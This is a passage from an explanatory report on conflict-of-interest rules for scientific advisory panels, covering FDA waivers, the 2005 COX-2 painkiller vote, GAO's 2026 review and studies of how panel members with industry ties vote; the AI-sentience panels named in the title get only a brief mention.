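# Conflict-of-interest rules for scientific advisory panels at the FDA, the EPA and EFSA, and their use for panels on AI sentience

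## What scientific advisory panels do and how their members are vetted

A scientific advisory panel is a group of outside experts that advises a government agency on technical questions, such as whether a drug works, how much of a pollutant people can safely breathe, or whether a food additive does harm. Many members are university scientists and doctors who serve part-time alongside their regular jobs. Many also have research grants, consulting contracts or shares that tie them to the industries the agency regulates. Agencies therefore need rules on who may serve, what members must declare and when they must step aside. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in the United States, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in the EU, have each rewritten their rules more than once. The EU and the United Nations have since adopted rules for their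 own scientific panels on AI. A panel judging whether an AI system is sentient, meaning capable of experiences that feel good or bad, would need such rules too.

A panel member has a conflict of interest when a financial or professional stake could sway their judgment on the matter before the panel, whether or not it does.

### Why agencies ask outsiders, and why they usually follow the advice

Agencies use advisory panels to get knowledge that their own staff lack and the credibility that comes with independent backing. In fiscal year 2003, 54 US agencies ran about 950 advisory panels with some 62,000 members, according to *Federal Advisory Committees* (2004), a review by GAO, the audit office of Congress. The panels reviewed research, judged grant proposals, recommended specific decisions and looked for long-range problems. A 1987 panel recommendation helped persuade the Department of Energy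 to undertake the Human Genome Project.

FDA panels usually give their advice by voting. A drug panel hears evidence in public, votes on a question such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and leaves the decision to the agency. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, reviewed all 409 meetings of the FDA's drug panels from 2010 to 2021. By November 2022 the agency had acted in line with 262 of the 298 votes they could compare, or 88%. It followed positive votes on new drugs more often than negative ones. The FDA approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that a panel had backed, but also 20 of the 60 that a panel had voted down, often years later, when new evidence may have come in.

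Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for why an agency follows advice it is free to ignore: the advisers may persuade the agency, they may predict what it was going to do anyway, or the agency may set up the panel to get the answer it wants. A high rate of agreement fits all three, so it is poor evidence of influence. Overruling a panel can draw criticism, as it did when the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after a near-unanimous vote against it. The agency can also avoid the problem by not convening a panel, and the number of drug panel meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021.

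European institutions have less freedom to act without scientific advice. In 1998 the Council of the EU withdrew its authorisation of bacitracin zinc, an antibiotic used in animal feed to promote growth, and the company Alpharma sued. In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Court of First Instance found no manifest error in the Council's view of the risk. But it held that when the scientific facts are complex, EU institutions may withdraw an authorisation without their scientific committee's opinion only in exceptional circumstances. It added that such advice must rest on "excellence, independence and transparency". On that reasoning, a badly vetted panel is a legal risk to the agency.

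### The kinds of rule

Agencies and legislatures have used seven main kinds of rule, often several at once.

- A bar keeps out anyone with a given tie: EFSA, for instance, treats industry employment and financial interests in industry as incompatible with work on its panels.
- A waiver lets a member with a disqualifying interest take part all the same, as when the FDA decides that its need for the member's expertise outweighs the potential conflict.
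- Recusal takes a member off one matter and leaves the rest of the appointment intact: a cardiologist who runs a trial of one drug sits out that drug and returns for the next.
- A declaration of interests is a form on which members list their jobs, holdings, grants and other ties. US advisers file theirs confidentially and leave out the dollar amounts, while EFSA makes its experts' annual declarations public.
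- A cooling-off period makes a person wait after a tie ends. EFSA's was two years for experts who had drawn more than 25% of their budget from private research funding, as Vos, Volpato and Bellenghi (2023), in *Independence and transparency policies of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)*, described it.
- A balance requirement applies to the panel as a whole: the FDA seats patient, community and industry representatives beside its scientists.
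- A limit on the appointing official restricts how the person who picks the panel may use that power, or the power to dismiss. President Obama in 2010 told agency heads to stop appointing federally registered lobbyists.

In the United States, which of these rules a member faces depends on the type of appointment. A special government employee is an outside expert who works for the government for no more than 130 days a year, gives their own best judgment and falls under federal ethics law. A representative member speaks openly for an interest, such as an industry or a union, and is not covered by the conflict-of-interest statutes. GAO estimated that only about 35% of advisory panel members were special government employees. It also found that the Departments of Agriculture, Energy and the Interior had appointed most or all of their members as representatives. These included scientists who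 were asked for impartial advice but did not have to be screened for conflicts.

### Financial interests, appearance issues and stated views

People use "conflict of interest" for three problems. A financial interest is a stake whose value the panel's advice could change, such as shares in the company whose drug is under review. An appearance issue is a tie that breaks no financial rule but would make a reasonable observer doubt the member's impartiality, such as a long friendship with the company's chief scientist. A stated view is a position the member has already taken in public on the question before the panel.

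Federal criminal law forbids special government employees to take part in a matter in which they or their spouse, minor child, business partner or employer has a financial interest, unless an exemption or a waiver applies. In the early 1990s officials read this so strictly that a single share or a $100 speaking fee counted. An Institute of Medicine committee studied the results at the FDA after the agency's commissioner, David Kessler, asked it to solve his "conflict of interest problem". The committee, whose findings are in the National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, found no signs that numerous members were deciding matters in which they had significant personal stakes. It did find that the law was so broad that it affected almost every member, and that the FDA had to consider waivers at nearly every meeting. The steady flow of waivers then made the system look compromised.

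That law does not cover stated views. A member who refuses to consider a hypothesis, however good the evidence, can still vote on it without breaking the law. The committee called this "intellectual bias" and thought it uncommon, but still wanted the FDA to ask members routinely about positions they had taken in public. It suggested excluding members entirely if those positions showed a closed mind. If the concern was a member's own earlier research, it preferred to let the member answer questions as a witness but not vote.

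Agencies need to know members' views to balance a panel, but an agency that excludes everyone who has voiced an opinion has no differing views left to balance. The Institute of Medicine committee did not resolve this difficulty. GAO treated past public statements as information for choosing a fair mix of members, not as grounds for exclusion. Of the nine departments and agencies it examined, only the EPA consistently gathered and used such information. An agency can combine exclusion with balancing if it excludes only people whose views evidence cannot change, but the committee thought this would be hard to prove except in clear cases.

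### The American statute and the European duty

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2010) recounts that panels had multiplied without much oversight, that many met behind closed doors, and that critics thought special interests had too much sway over officials. The current text, in the United States Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), leaves decisions to the government. It calls for membership "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and for safeguards against inappropriate influence on the advice by special interests or the appointing authority. Panels must announce their meetings, open them to the public and keep detailed minutes, though an agency head may close part of a meeting by giving written reasons.

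EFSA began work in 2002, after the BSE ("mad cow") crisis and other food scares. Its founding law, the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002), tasks it with expressing its own conclusions independently. Article 37 requires the scientists on its panels to act "independently of any external influence" and to declare their interests. EFSA's own policies give the details, including which ties disqualify a scientist and how staff screen them. Bernhard Url, then the agency's director, explained the reason for these rules in Food Safety News' *More independence for the European Food Safety Authority* (2017), saying that the advice "has little value unless it is trusted".

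### Expertise and ties come together

All of these rules involve a trade-off between expertise and independence. The people who know most about a product are often the people its maker has hired, because companies and agencies look for the same expertise. By the early 1990s, drug and device companies increasingly relied on academic researchers to develop and test their products, and the FDA was recruiting its panels from the same group. Congress had responded to the same problem in 1962 by creating the category of special government employee, with looser conflict rules than those for regular staff, because the ordinary rules made it hard to hire outside experts. Vos and colleagues saw the same tension at EFSA, where screening experts' interests against the agency's whole remit, and not just the work of their own panel, might reduce its scientific excellence.

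A report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, proposed that panel members fully disclose every financial tie and that no tie disqualify them. The Institute of Medicine committee rejected this because it would let members with clear conflicts take part and would make the panel appear less objective.

Richard Merrill, a member of that committee, proposed grading the ties. He argued that a large shareholding should worry an agency more than a small one, and a member's own income more than the employer's. He also thought a current grant riskier than a finished one, because the fear of losing money now is probably stronger than the hope of getting some later. He offered no data for these judgments. Still, grading is probably the most sensible way to handle the trade-off, because it excludes experts only for the ties most likely to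 matter and keeps those whose connections are remote.

### Three tests of a rule

A strict conflict-of-interest rule can still fail to protect scientific judgment. Three tests help to tell whether a rule worked: whether it changed who sat on the panel, whether it changed votes or conclusions, and whether it held when the appointing official wanted a different result.

Membership is the easiest thing to check. The European Public Health Alliance, a campaign group, reported that EFSA's 2011–2012 policy had kept 85 experts off its panels, which the group counted as some improvement. In the United States, *Twisted Advice*, from the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest, reports that several panels responded to criticism by relabelling their representative members as special government employees and keeping the same people. Relabelling has some value because it brings members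 under ethics law, but it doesn't change the panel if the agency neither screens them nor makes them step aside.

The effect of conflicts of interest on votes and conclusions matters more and is much harder to measure. Nobody can observe how an excluded scientist would have voted. Members also talk before they vote, so one persuasive member can move several others, and dropping that member's vote from the count does not undo the effect. Comparing the votes of members with and without company ties does not show whether the ties changed any votes, since a doctor may consult for a company because she already thinks its drug works.

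A conflict-of-interest rule can also change votes without changing the result. In 2018 an FDA panel backed the drug volanesorsen by 12 votes to 8. If a stricter rule had removed three of the twelve supporters, the panel would still have backed it, 9 to 8. EFSA's *Trusted science* explains that when EFSA takes measures against an expert for leaving out a relevant interest, it reviews the work to see how much that expert influenced it. This review is a useful check on a single opinion, but it cannot show the effect of a rule across hundreds of opinions.

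The last test concerns the people who choose the panel. Financial rules offer little protection against a biased choice, because an official can appoint scientists who own no shares but already agree with him. The FDA has plenty of room to choose, since temporary members made up half of those who voted at 88 of its meetings, according to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*. The majority view among temporary members matched the agency's eventual action 87.5% of the time, compared with 80.7% for permanent members. That gap could be due to chance, so it is no clear sign that the FDA was using temporary seats to get the recommendations it wanted.

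The balance requirement is the American rule best suited to restraining an appointing official, but judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce it. In *Center for Policy Analysis v. Office U.S. Trade* (2008), Judge Smith wrote for a federal appeals court that judges could not review the balance of the trade panels in that case. A judge in *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods* had argued in a separate opinion that Congress meant the requirement "to constrain executive discretion" and that courts could apply it. The Act's wording is also unclear. Its guidelines apply to panels that agencies create themselves only "to the extent they are applicable", and the National Academies pointed out in 2005 that the Act never defines that extent.

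A sharper test of the Act's balance requirement involved the panel that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on vaccines. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 of its members and chose replacements. In March 2026, a federal judge, Brian Murphy, concluded that Kennedy had not complied with the requirement and blocked 13 of the appointees (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The government appealed. At the hearing on October 6, the appeals court's chief judge, David Barron, said that the order did not explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified. The block was still in place at that point, and the agency was getting no advice from the panel, which had canceled two meetings and had not met since Murphy's ruling.

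## FDA waivers from the 2005 painkiller vote to the present

In February 2005 the FDA asked 32 outside experts whether three painkillers, Vioxx, Bextra and Celebrex, should be on the market. All three were COX-2 inhibitors, which companies had developed to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs such as ibuprofen. Merck had withdrawn Vioxx the previous September, after a long trial found that patients taking it had heart attacks, strokes and other serious cardiovascular events at about twice the rate of patients taking a placebo. Later data linked Pfizer's two drugs, Bextra and Celebrex, to the same kind of harm. After a three-day meeting, the panel voted 31 to 1 that Celebrex's benefits justified keeping it on sale. The vote for Bextra was 17 to 13, with two abstentions, and for letting Vioxx back it was 17 to 15.

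On February 25 the New York Times reported that ten of the 32 panel members had recently consulted for Merck, Pfizer or Novartis, which wanted to sell a similar drug. CBS News' *Was Painkiller Panel Stacked?* reported that those ten had voted 9 to 1 for Bextra and 9 to 1 for Vioxx. Without them, Bextra would have lost 8 to 12 and Vioxx 8 to 14. Celebrex would have passed anyway, since only one member opposed it.

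### What the ten votes prove

The ten members' votes decided two of the three results, those for Bextra and Vioxx. Neither drug was likely to have won if ten other people had held those seats. Bextra would have needed support from eight of the ten replacements and Vioxx from nine, but only eight of the other 22 members backed each drug. Chance is also a poor explanation for the gap between the ten members and the other 22. Ten names drawn at random from the 32 would include nine or more Vioxx supporters less than 1% of the time.

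None of this shows that company money changed a vote, since a member's specialty could explain both the consulting and the vote. Rheumatologists prescribe these drugs every day, and they are the doctors an arthritis-drug maker would most want to hire. Jenkins and Seligman, senior FDA officials writing after the meeting, noted in *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (2005) that the practicing rheumatologists on the panel strongly favored keeping Bextra available so that doctors and patients could decide for themselves.

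The ten also had ties to different companies. A Merck consultant who voted for Bextra was helping a competitor. A Novartis consultant might have gained from a rival drug's withdrawal, or from the whole class of drugs staying on the market. The reported totals combine all ten members' votes, so they don't show whether members favored the company that had paid them.

The figure of ten depended on which ties were counted. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, which checked the members' affiliations for the newspaper, found 17 more members with other links to drugmakers. Three of those links were to Merck or Pfizer, but the group considered them too old to be relevant, according to NZ Herald's *Vioxx 'conflicts' queried*. On that count, only five of the 32 members had no link, and a ban on every industry tie would have left the FDA with almost no panel. CJR's *Science in the Public*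 (2005) quotes John Farrar, a neurologist on the panel whose research Pfizer had supported, arguing that the agency would struggle to find good people who had never spoken to a drug company. It also summarizes the view of Christopher Seeger, a lawyer for people suing over Vioxx, that members were afraid to vote no because they might lose lucrative trial work.

The panel agreed unanimously that studies had shown a cardiovascular risk from Celebrex and from Bextra, but its members split over whether the benefits were worth that risk. If the ties had any effect, it was probably on how members weighed the risk rather than whether they recognized it.

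The FDA did not follow either of the disputed votes. In April it asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra, and Pfizer suspended sales. Jenkins and Seligman thought the cardiovascular risk alone would not have justified withdrawal, because no data showed Bextra to be worse than similar drugs. But the agency had also received seven reports of deaths from severe skin reactions, more than 20 other drugs of the same broad type were on the market, and no study had shown an advantage for Bextra. They wanted a new panel to consider Vioxx before any return to the market. Celebrex stayed on sale, and the FDA asked for a boxed warning on its label and on the labels of other prescription drugs of the same type.

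The vote did more damage to the FDA's credibility. Before the meeting, an official had read out a statement clearing the members of conflicts on the grounds that the meeting concerned "issues of broad applicability" and that the FDA was not approving any product. That was a weak argument, since the panel went on to vote on three products by name, one of which had brought in $3.3 billion the year before. Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Finance Committee, wrote to the agency on the day of the newspaper report to ask for fuller disclosure (Pink Sheet, *COX-2 Cmte. Conflict Of Interest Disclosure Is Subject Of Grassley Inquiry*). The panel's own chair, Alastair Wood, was disappointed that the FDA had not disclosed members' ties more clearly. An FDA spokeswoman replied that the agency had screened the members under the same strict guidelines it applied to all its panels, but if so, the guidelines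 themselves were inadequate.

### The criminal bar and its two waivers

The criminal statute behind those guidelines is section 208 of Title 18, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (United States Code, 2009). It prohibits government employees, including special government employees, from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter while knowing that they have a financial interest in it. Giving advice counts as taking part, so the statute covers a panel member who votes on a drug, even though the FDA makes the decision.

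Under the statute, a member's interests include those of the member's spouse, minor children, business partners and employer. They also include those of any organization the member serves as an officer, director or trustee, and of anyone with whom the member is negotiating or has arranged a future job.

For academic doctors, the employer's financial interests matter most. If a university has a grant that depends on the drug under review, a professor there has a disqualifying interest once she knows about the grant, even if she receives none of the money.

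Two limits on the bar help to explain the 2005 vote. First, the bar applies only to a "particular matter", such as an application, a contract or a claim. The statement about "broad applicability" seems to have relied on this limit, and Jenkins and Seligman also called the session a general issues meeting. Second, the interest must be current. Williams (2009) explained in *FDA Advisory Committee Conflict of Interest* that federal regulations define "financial interest" broadly, as any potential for gain or loss. Shares qualify, but a consulting job that ended last year usually does not, because the panel's advice can no longer change what the member earned from it.

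A member with a disqualifying interest may not take part unless an exemption or a waiver applies. The Office of Government Ethics, which sets ethics rules for the executive branch, exempts interests it considers too remote or too small to matter. Any other disqualifying interest requires one of two kinds of waiver, usually known by their paragraph numbers.

Any federal employee is eligible for a (b)(1) waiver. The panel member must first disclose the interest in full. Before the meeting, the official responsible for the appointment must then decide in writing that the interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the integrity of the member's work.

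A (b)(3) waiver is only for special government employees on advisory panels. The official reviews the member's declaration of interests and certifies in writing that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential for a conflict. The official does not have to find that the interest is harmless, so a member with a large shareholding can receive a waiver if the agency needs their expertise badly enough.

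A weakness of both waivers is that the person who weighs the need for a member against the conflict is also responsible for the appointment, and so is likely to want that member on the panel. The statute sets no threshold for how scarce an expertise must be to outweigh a given sum of money.

### How the waiver rules changed

In 2005, FDA staff used a document called *FDA Waiver Criteria 2000* to help decide on waivers. In the notice announcing the document's replacement, FDA (2008) said that the criteria tried to cover a complex set of variables and left much to discretion, so staff had trouble reaching consistent results that the public could readily understand.

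Congress changed the law in September 2007, after more bad publicity about the panels. As first enacted, the new section 712 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act barred members from taking part in any matter in which they or their immediate family had a financial interest that the panel's advice could affect. It allowed a waiver only when necessary to give the panel "essential expertise". That was stricter than the (b)(3) test, at least on paper, because being useful was no longer enough. The FDA could also let a member join the discussion without voting.

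Section 712 also limited how often panel members could take part in meetings under waivers. The FDA first had to calculate a base rate for fiscal year 2007 by dividing the number of times members took part under a waiver by the total number of times members took part. The rate could not exceed 95% of that base in 2008, and this limit fell by five percentage points a year to 75% in 2012. If the base rate had been 16%, the cap would have started at 15.2% and ended at 12%. These reductions were fairly modest, and the cap applied to the FDA as a whole, so the agency could use its waivers on the panels where independent experts were hardest to find.

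In August 2008 the FDA issued guidance that was stricter than Congress had required. For meetings from December of that year, it generally excluded members whose disqualifying interests, combined with those of their spouse and minor children, exceeded $50,000, "regardless of the need for her expertise". The limit did not cover interests that a member had only through an employer, such as a university's. The guidance also applied the essential-expertise test to every waiver and ruled out waivers for some conflicts that the agency considered significant.

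Sidney Wolfe, who directed the health research group at the consumer organization Public Citizen, thought the FDA had weakened its draft guidance. The draft would have let panel members with interests under $50,000 speak but not vote, while the final version let the agency consider waivers that would allow them to vote. He still called the guidance a step in the right direction in *FDA Advisers Must Abide by New Financial Limits*, a news story reposted by the Cancer Prevention and Treatment Fund.

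Congress then reversed much of its own reform in a 2012 law. From October of that year, the law removed the cap, section 712's separate bar and its essential-expertise test, leaving section 208 and its two waivers as the only legal test again. The current version of section 712, in *Title 21* of the United States Code, also requires the FDA, at least every 180 days, to ask product developers as well as patient groups and professional societies to suggest new members.

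The FDA must still post on its website, at least 15 days before a meeting, the type, nature and size of the interest behind each waiver and its reasons for granting the waiver. If the agency learns of an interest less than 30 days before the meeting, it must post the details as soon as it can, and no later than the day of the meeting. This rule has probably lasted longer than the others because it doesn't keep any experts off a panel. It would have revealed the consulting ties of 2005 only if the FDA had treated them as conflicts that needed a waiver.

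In 2019, the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance, including the $50,000 ceiling, intending to update it for the 2012 law and other changes in its policies, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). The FDA had not published a replacement by March 2026.

### One member under each set of rules

In an invented case that illustrates these changes, the FDA wants Dr. Hale, a rheumatologist at a state university, on a panel that will vote on one company's arthritis drug. She owns $20,000 of the company's shares and her husband owns $15,000. The company is also paying her university $400,000 to test the drug, in a trial she knows about but has no part in.

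The vote concerns one company's application, so it is a particular matter. Under Section 208, Dr. Hale's own shares, her husband's shares and the university's grant all count as her interests. If none of the exemptions for small or remote interests applies, she cannot take part unless she gets a waiver.

Under the 2000 criteria, staff would have weighed a long list of factors in her case, and according to the FDA itself, two reviewers might well have reached different conclusions.

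In 2009 it was easier to predict whether she could vote. The couple's shares were worth $35,000, which was below the ceiling, and the $400,000 grant did not count toward it. The FDA could have let her vote if it found her expertise essential, had not reached that year's cap on waivers, and the guidance did not rule out her kind of conflict. It would have had to post the details before the meeting. If the shares had been worth $70,000, she would generally not have taken part, even if the panel needed her.

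Today an official could find the shares too small to matter under (b)(1), or certify under (b)(3) that the need for Dr. Hale outweighs the conflict. No cap or published ceiling applies, so even $70,000 in shares might not disqualify her, and an outsider could not predict the decision. The public would still see the waiver 15 days before the meeting.

There was a decent reason for the 2008 ceiling to count the $70,000 in shares but not the $400,000 grant. Dr. Hale and her husband own the shares, while the grant goes to an institution with thousands of employees and would not make her any richer. This reasoning is much weaker for a professor who runs the trial herself and whose staff depend on the money.

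If the couple sold the shares and the trial ended before the meeting, section 208 would probably no longer apply to her. The FDA could still consider whether her recent ties create the appearance of a conflict, and the public would not learn how it decided.

### Waiver counts and empty seats

Waivers have become much rarer. In 2008, an earlier GAO review counted 200 members with at least one conflict-of-interest determination, about 16% of the participants at 83 meetings. That figure includes permissions for appearance issues as well as financial waivers, so the share with financial waivers alone may have been lower. From fiscal year 2015 to 2024, the share of participants with financial waivers ranged from zero to almost 4% a year. GAO also cites two statistical studies that found that waivers on drug panels declined from 1997 onward and linked the drop after late 2008 to the 2007 law.

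A consultant's report gave the FDA some reason to worry about filling seats under the cap. Eastern Research Group studied 16 panels for the agency in 2007 and stressed how hard it was to find highly qualified experts without conflicts. According to Williams's summary, members with waivers appeared significantly more qualified than those without. Stricter rules could therefore keep some of the best people off a panel, even if the FDA filled every seat.

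Wolfe disagreed. He expected the share of members with conflicts to fall over time, and thought much would depend on how hard the FDA looked for people without conflicts.

The later figures somewhat support Wolfe's position. If the cap had forced the FDA to turn away experts it needed, the waiver rate should have risen again after Congress removed the cap in 2012, but from 2015 on it stayed below 4%. The 2008 guidance may have held the rate down for part of that time, but the rate still did not pass 4% after the FDA withdrew the guidance in 2019.

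It is hard to tell how far conflicts of interest caused vacancies on FDA panels in the years when waivers were capped. The 2007 law required the FDA to report how many seats were vacant but not why, and slow paperwork can leave a seat empty as easily as a conflict can. The 2012 law was the first to require the agency to count separately the people who missed a meeting because of a disqualifying interest.

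GAO's newer counts for the FDA's drug panels suggest that a typical panel now loses about one member per meeting to conflict rules.

| | Opioid panels, June 2018 to May 2025 | Cancer drug panel, June 2018 to September 2024 | All 17 other drug panels, including cancer, June 2018 to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 17 | 26 | 107 |
| Invitations to members | 496 | 673 | 2,566 |
| Recusals | 15 (3.0%) | 57 (8.5%) | 123 (4.8%) |
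| Financial waivers | 1 (0.2%) | 24 (3.6%) | 51 (2.0%) |

The cancer drug panel accounted for about a quarter of the invitations in the last column but almost half of both the recusals and the waivers. Cancer specialists may have more ties to drug companies than other doctors. If so, the same limit for every panel would mainly restrict the cancer panel, which is an argument for letting the FDA allocate waivers among panels, as the 2007 cap did.

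The recusal figures probably understate how many experts the conflict-of-interest rules kept off panels. The figures leave out experts whom the FDA never invited, perhaps because it already knew of their ties.

### The undisclosed appearance reviews

Section 502 of the federal ethics regulations covers appearance issues, which can arise even when a member passes the financial test. The agency can grant an appearance authorization, which works much like a waiver, if it decides that its interest in having the member take part outweighs the concern that a reasonable person might question the member's impartiality.

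Unlike financial waivers, the FDA does not publish these authorizations. Its officials told GAO that ethics regulations generally forbid publishing them because members' financial disclosure reports are confidential, and that the agency can release financial waivers only because a separate regulation requires it.

For its drug panels, the FDA has granted more appearance authorizations, which are secret, than financial waivers, which it publishes on its website. It granted 87 authorizations for those panels in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, and 51 waivers from June 2018 to the end of fiscal year 2024. The published waivers therefore cover well under half of the cases in which the agency let a drug panel member take part despite a recognized problem. Across all its panels, the FDA granted 123 authorizations in those seven fiscal years. An earlier study counted 201 at 385 meetings between 2008 and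 2014.

This gap matters for cases like the one in 2005, because a recent consultant with no current stake in the company may fall outside section 208 and come under section 502. The FDA's June 2016 draft guidance on appearance issues describes situations in which ties more than a year old could still raise doubts about a member. The agency has made that general approach public, but readers cannot check how it was applied to any particular member.

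Other critics argue instead that the FDA uses these reviews to exclude too many people. Public Citizen and seven other groups objected in *Comments on the FDA's Draft Guidance on Procedures for Evaluating Appearance Issues* that the agency was inappropriately keeping members out of meetings for "intellectual bias". The phrase does not appear in the draft guidance, but the groups reported that FDA staff routinely used it in screening. If they were right, the FDA was treating a stated view as if it were a conflict of interest. A scientist who had publicly criticized a drug could lose a seat while a colleague who had consulted for its maker received an authorization to participate. Outsiders cannot inspect the screening process, so they cannot tell whether this has happened.

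### GAO's 2026 review

GAO's March 2026 report gives the fullest recent account of how the FDA screens its panels. Senate appropriators had asked for it, particularly because of questions about industry influence on the two panels that review opioid painkillers. GAO examined all 17 meetings that those panels held between June 2018 and May 2025.

Members first declare, in confidence, their interests related to the meeting's topic. FDA ethics staff check the declarations for conflicts of interest or the appearance of one. When they find either, they work with the drug center's staff, who decided what expertise the meeting needed, to determine whether to recuse the member or seek permission for them to take part. The agency relies on these declarations, and officials told GAO that they do not check other sources, which they consider unreliable or not directly relevant.

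That position is surprising because in 2005 reporters and a consumer group found the ten members' ties largely in medical journals and other public records. Those records can be outdated or incomplete, but they would at least give the staff a reason to ask a member about a possible tie. GAO's counts have the same limit, since they leave out anything members omitted from the form and the screening didn't catch.

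The FDA issued 496 invitations to members for the 17 meetings, an average of 29 per meeting. These led to seven appearance authorizations, one financial waiver and 15 recusals, including cases in which members withdrew themselves. GAO called these results comparable to those of other FDA panels. The recusal rate was within the usual range, but waivers were about a tenth as common as on the other drug panels.

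The single waiver was for a January 2025 meeting about an injection to treat leg pain from a slipped disc. The panel member owned shares in two competing firms, worth between $25,000 and $50,000 in total. The FDA decided that it needed the member's expertise and that the interest was too small to be likely to affect the member's work. It took into account that the shares made up less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate. The agency posted the waiver 18 days before the meeting and announced it at the start of the meeting.

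The 2008 ceiling was based only on the dollar amount, but this waiver suggests that FDA staff now consider how much an interest matters to the particular person. That is more realistic, since $40,000 means less to a millionaire than to a junior professor. But it also allows a rich member to hold a larger stake than a poor one and still get a waiver, which would be hard to defend to a suspicious public. One case does not show how the FDA usually decides, and the agency has not published a rule.

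The 2012 law requires the FDA to publish guidance on how it reviews interests that members disclose but that do not disqualify them. GAO's main concern was that the FDA had not done so more than 13 years later. The withdrawn 2008 guidance had set out ten steps for deciding whether a member had a conflict and whether the need for the member outweighed it. In July 2025, FDA officials told GAO that they had drafted a replacement, but it was still under internal review and they gave no release date. The FDA also had not posted the method it was using in the meantime.

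GAO also looked at guest speakers, experts the FDA invites to address a panel without joining it. Of the 22 who spoke to the opioid panels, 15 made statements about their financial interests. Some had taken consulting fees from drug companies. Guest speakers must fill in a disclosure form, but the FDA can let one with a conflict speak without a formal waiver if the speaker acknowledges the interest at the meeting. An internal manual covers the procedure but does not explain how staff should decide whether to let such a speaker take part.

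The rules are even looser for members of the public who speak at meetings, whom the FDA encourages to declare their interests but cannot require to do so. Speakers made a disclosure statement in 109 of the 137 public presentations at the 17 meetings, and most of those statements reported no related interest. A few speakers had accepted travel or lodging from the company whose drug was under review, or had come at its request. Six of the ten researchers and advocacy groups that GAO interviewed were concerned about financial conflicts among public speakers at FDA meetings generally. These speakers have no vote, but a patient's story can influence a panel, so members should know if the drug's maker paid for the patient's travel.

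GAO made three recommendations. It asked the FDA to:

- set a timetable for publishing the guidance that the law requires;
- post on its website how it currently identifies members' financial conflicts and decides whether those members may take part;
- do the same for guest speakers, covering both financial conflicts and appearance issues.

The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, generally agreed with the recommendations and promised to develop guidance and share milestones. All three are about openness. None would tighten the test for a waiver, bring back a ceiling or make the FDA check members' declarations, so the agency could carry out all three and still seat the same people.

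### Industry members and the new expert panels

The FDA's leaders have lately focused on panel members who represent industry. In April 2025 the commissioner announced that the agency would remove them wherever the law allowed, to reduce the perceived influence of companies and rebuild public trust.

The announced change was smaller than it sounded. On the opioid panels, for example, the industry member has no vote, so removing that person could not change a count like the one in 2005, where the ten disputed members were all voting experts. A non-voting member can still influence the discussion, but the other participants know that this influence comes from industry.

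The law is also an obstacle for drug panels, because Congress requires them to include a representative of drug manufacturers not directly affected by the matter under review, and the commissioner cannot waive that requirement. In March 2026, almost a year after the announcement, GAO still described the two opioid panels as ones that may include a non-voting industry member.

The FDA has also begun to take advice from what it calls expert panels, roundtables of scientists who review evidence and recommend regulatory action. It held five of these meetings in 2025. FDA officials told GAO that the Federal Advisory Committee Act does not apply to these panels, and GAO left them out of its review. Section 712 covers only panels under that Act, so if the officials are right, the section does not require the FDA to publish the invited experts' financial interests.

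## What studies show about members with industry ties and about disclosure

In the 2005 painkiller vote, members with company ties backed the disputed drugs far more often than their colleagues did, but that was only one meeting. Researchers have also used the FDA's published transcripts to compare votes and ties across hundreds of drug meetings. Most of the differences they found are small, and their findings conflict on which ties matter.

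The studies separate ties to the sponsor, the company whose drug the panel is reviewing, from ties to its competitors.

### Recounting the votes without tied members

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, studied 221 meetings of 16 FDA drug panels from 2001 to 2004. Peter Lurie worked at Public Citizen, a frequent critic of the FDA. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voter declared a financial tie. Voters declared ties in 28% of their appearances overall, from 10% on the reproductive health panel to 51% on the anesthetics panel. The rate was 20% or lower on seven of the 16 panels, which Lurie's team took as a sign that the FDA could find experts without ties if it tried hard enough. That may be too optimistic, since experts in some fields do much more company work than those in others.

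To study voting, the team picked one yes-or-no question about a specific drug from each meeting that had one, which left 76 meetings. Members with industry ties voted on 43 of these questions, and recounting without their votes would not have reversed any result.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*, the FDA's supporters praised the study as proof that the agency's conflict-of-interest policies were working. The newspaper reported that none of the results at 221 meetings would have changed, but the recount covered only 43 of those meetings. The study also could not have included the 2005 painkiller vote, because the vote fell outside the study's dates and the FDA had classed the meeting as general.

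The recount is not good evidence of bias either. Excluding voters with industry ties made the margin less favorable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favorable at eight, but much of that difference is arithmetic. If a panel votes 10 to 0 for a drug and three of the ten have ties, removing those three cuts the margin from ten to seven, whether or not money influenced anyone. Up to half of the votes in the recount were unanimous in the drug's favor.

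A better test compares voters with and without ties at the same meeting, because they judge the same drug on the same evidence. Using this comparison, Lurie and colleagues found that voters with ties to a competitor were 1.20 times as likely as others to support the drug. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.12 to 1.28. For ties of any kind, the ratio was 1.10 (interval 1.03 to 1.17). For ties to the sponsor it was 0.74, but there were only 11 usable meetings, and the interval of 0.39 to 1.39 was too wide to show whether sponsor ties raised or lowered support.

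A ratio of 1.10 means that if half of the voters without industry ties backed a drug, about 55% of those with ties did. The ratio applies to individual votes, and one vote rarely decides a panel's result, so the paper is wrong to describe it as a 10% greater chance, for each person with ties, that the *meeting* would favor the drug.

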